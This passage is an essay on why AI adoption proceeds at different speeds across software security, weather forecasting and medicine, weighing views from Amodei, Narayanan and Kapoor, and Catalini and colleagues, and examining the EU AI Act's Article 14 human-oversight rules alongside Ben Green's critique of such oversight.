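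Repairing a program requires almost no physical waiting, because a computer can usually build and test the new version within hours. Yet in April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that more than 99% of them were still unpatched. Anthropic reported that figure soon after the discoveries, so we can't use it to estimate how long a typical repair takes. Later that month, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 flaws the same model had found.

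Mozilla employs security engineers and has extensive tests and a browser that updates itself. Many other programs depend on one or two volunteers, who have to confirm each report and then repair the flaw without breaking something else. A reproducible attack is good evidence that a flaw is real, but writing a safe repair requires some understanding of the program. Bad reports also take up the volunteers' time. In January 2026, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after receiving too many worthless reports, many of them written with AI.

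Formal law plays a small part for most software. By custom, people who find a flaw keep the details private for a while, often 90 days, so that developers can repair it first. Users then have to install the patch. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt hospitals across England, where many computers still lacked the patch. Attackers can use a flaw without waiting for approval, so slow institutions do more harm here than they do with a new material.

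### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters adopted AI quickly. Huawei and Google DeepMind first described AI models whose forecasts rivalled the best conventional ones in papers from late 2022. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies many national weather services, began publishing experimental forecasts from its own AI model in October 2023. It made the model part of its regular service in February 2025, a little over two years after the papers.

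Forecasters could test AI models with little waiting. They had decades of detailed weather records, so they could train a model on earlier years and test it on later ones. They could also check a new ten-day forecast within ten days, and the centre could repeat that test every day at thousands of places. No regulator had to approve each model. The centre already employed people who could build and evaluate forecasting systems, and the AI model produced the same kinds of maps and numbers as the old one, so other people hardly had to change how they worked.

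Nobody can explain in detail how an AI weather model gets from today's weather to next week's, but forecasters still used it because they could check its record. They also kept the conventional model running alongside it. This is a sensible precaution because past weather data contain few extreme storms, and a model that is excellent on average may still fail on one. The conventional model also provides the description of current weather that the AI model needs to start from.

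### Can more intelligence shorten the slow steps?

The drug and weather cases differ mainly in how long people had to wait for a reliable test. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), expects AI to shorten many such waits. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists five things that limit what greater intelligence can achieve:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow;
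- a lack of data;
- systems too complex or chaotic to predict;
- constraints from people, including laws and habits;
- the laws of physics.

Even so, he guesses that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is sceptical that it could produce 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

Amodei accepts that trials involve a lot of bureaucracy, but he thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. He is right that smaller effects require larger trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a trial needs roughly 16/*d*² patients in each group. That is 400 patients per group for a *d* of 0.2, and 25 for a *d* of 0.8. A much more effective drug would therefore shorten recruitment,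 which seems to have taken a long time for rentosertib.

A small trial reveals less about safety. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that a trial giving it to 50 people will include no such case. Even with a stronger drug, researchers must also follow patients for a year to learn how they will be after a year. Amodei points out that regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months and argues that two might have been enough. But those vaccines had advantages that a drug for a slow lung disease lacks: infections were so common that the trials quickly showed whether the vaccines worked, and governments had paid for production in advance.

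A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei is too cautious, because nobody can confidently rule out ways around most of these bottlenecks. That is fair, but somebody still has to find them. For the lung disease, one might be a blood test that reliably predicts how well a patient will breathe a year later. Researchers would first have to follow patients for a year to show that the test is reliable.

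The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the spread of those products through society. They expect the last step to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

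They predict that AI will spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The example is a good reason for hospitals to be cautious, but weaker evidence that they are, because they were already using the tool when outsiders discovered how badly it worked.

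Weather forecasting is an exception to a simple version of their prediction, since a missed storm can kill people, but it fits their more detailed argument better. They contrast self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous, with AlphaZero, which could learn from millions of harmless games. Developers can also train and test a weather model on past data without hurting anyone, and the forecasting centre replaced one part of a system without redesigning the rest. High stakes therefore seem to slow adoption most when people cannot test a solution safely before using it.

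### When it pays to skip the check

Competition could push institutions to rely on AI for dangerous tasks before it is reliable, although Narayanan and Kapoor assume that institutions will usually insist on reliability first. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which the cost of automating work keeps falling, while the cost of checking that work falls much more slowly because checking depends on human time and experience. In this model, people's capacity to check becomes the scarce resource. The economists call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone".

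Catalini and his co-authors argue that a company can rationally use unchecked work in this zone. For example, suppose a full check costs a company $30, and 2% of unchecked jobs contain a serious error that costs the company $200 and other people $5,000. By skipping the check, the company saves $30 and loses an average of $4, while other people lose an average of $100. A law that made the company pay for all the damage would make checking worthwhile. They recommend liability rules of this kind, along with public investment in checking.

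Much as they predict, the software company doubled its output while people reviewed a smaller share of the changes. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Catalini warns that companies are building up hidden risks that they will eventually have to deal with. The software company's flat revert rate does not rule out such risks.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work partly by doing routine tasks when they are young, and companies are giving those tasks to AI systems. Senior experts are helping to train the systems that could replace them. The economists warn against relying on AI reviewers to make up for the shortage.

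However, their assumption that checking will keep taking a lot of work is too general. Lean can check a proof of 17 million lines in minutes, and Bun's tests replaced months of reading. The mathematician Terence Tao also thinks that ideas now take almost no effort to produce and that verification has become the bottleneck. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he compares journals and conferences to old roads that cannot handle cars. He would like mathematicians to build new infrastructure for machine-made proofs, such as libraries of rough proofs that people later improve. That could make checking much easier in mathematics, but it would not shorten a clinical trial.

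### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Laws can slow the use of AI by requiring a person to watch over it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems the act classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring, education and migration. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

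- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, the article does not require anyone to check every output or be able to explain how the system produced it.

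None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the act, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the act that contains Article 14.

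Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the Omnibus came into force on 27 July, only six days before the original rules would have applied. The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an official announcement, presents the change as a step towards a more competitive Europe. Competition can therefore lead legislators to postpone checks, just as it can lead companies to skip them.

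### Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that such rules would protect people even if they applied today. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress officials' freedom to use their own judgement, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can get around the first kind by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The other two kinds rely on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and Green finds that most research suggests they can't do so reliably.

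Green's examples include both over-reliance and bad corrections. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overruled algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more people were held. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. He concludes that oversight rules give a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and then blame a junior employee when something goes wrong.

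Article 14 partly addresses this. It mentions automation bias and places duties on the companies that design the systems, so it does not rely only on the people who use them. But people can know about a bias and still fail to resist it, and flawed advice could still mislead physicians who had trained in using AI. Article 14 also sets no maximum miss rate and no method for measuring whether oversight works.

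Green's conclusion is stronger than the evidence in one respect. He acknowledges that staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and later experiments found that people judged AI answers more accurately when they saw good evidence. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors also prevents more harm than no reviewer if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway. But if the agency adopts the algorithm only because a reviewer is there, the 60% of errors that the reviewer misses cause harm that would not otherwise have happened.

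He proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could use the algorithm only with approval. The weather centre did something similar, without the public vote, when it tested its AI model for more than a year before relying on it.

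This would also change where the delay occurs. If an office makes 100,000 decisions a year and an employee spends five minutes checking each, the checks take more than 8,000 hours a year. A review before adoption happens only once, unless the algorithm changes. But developers now replace leading AI models every few months, so an agency that needed a year to approve one would always be using an old version.
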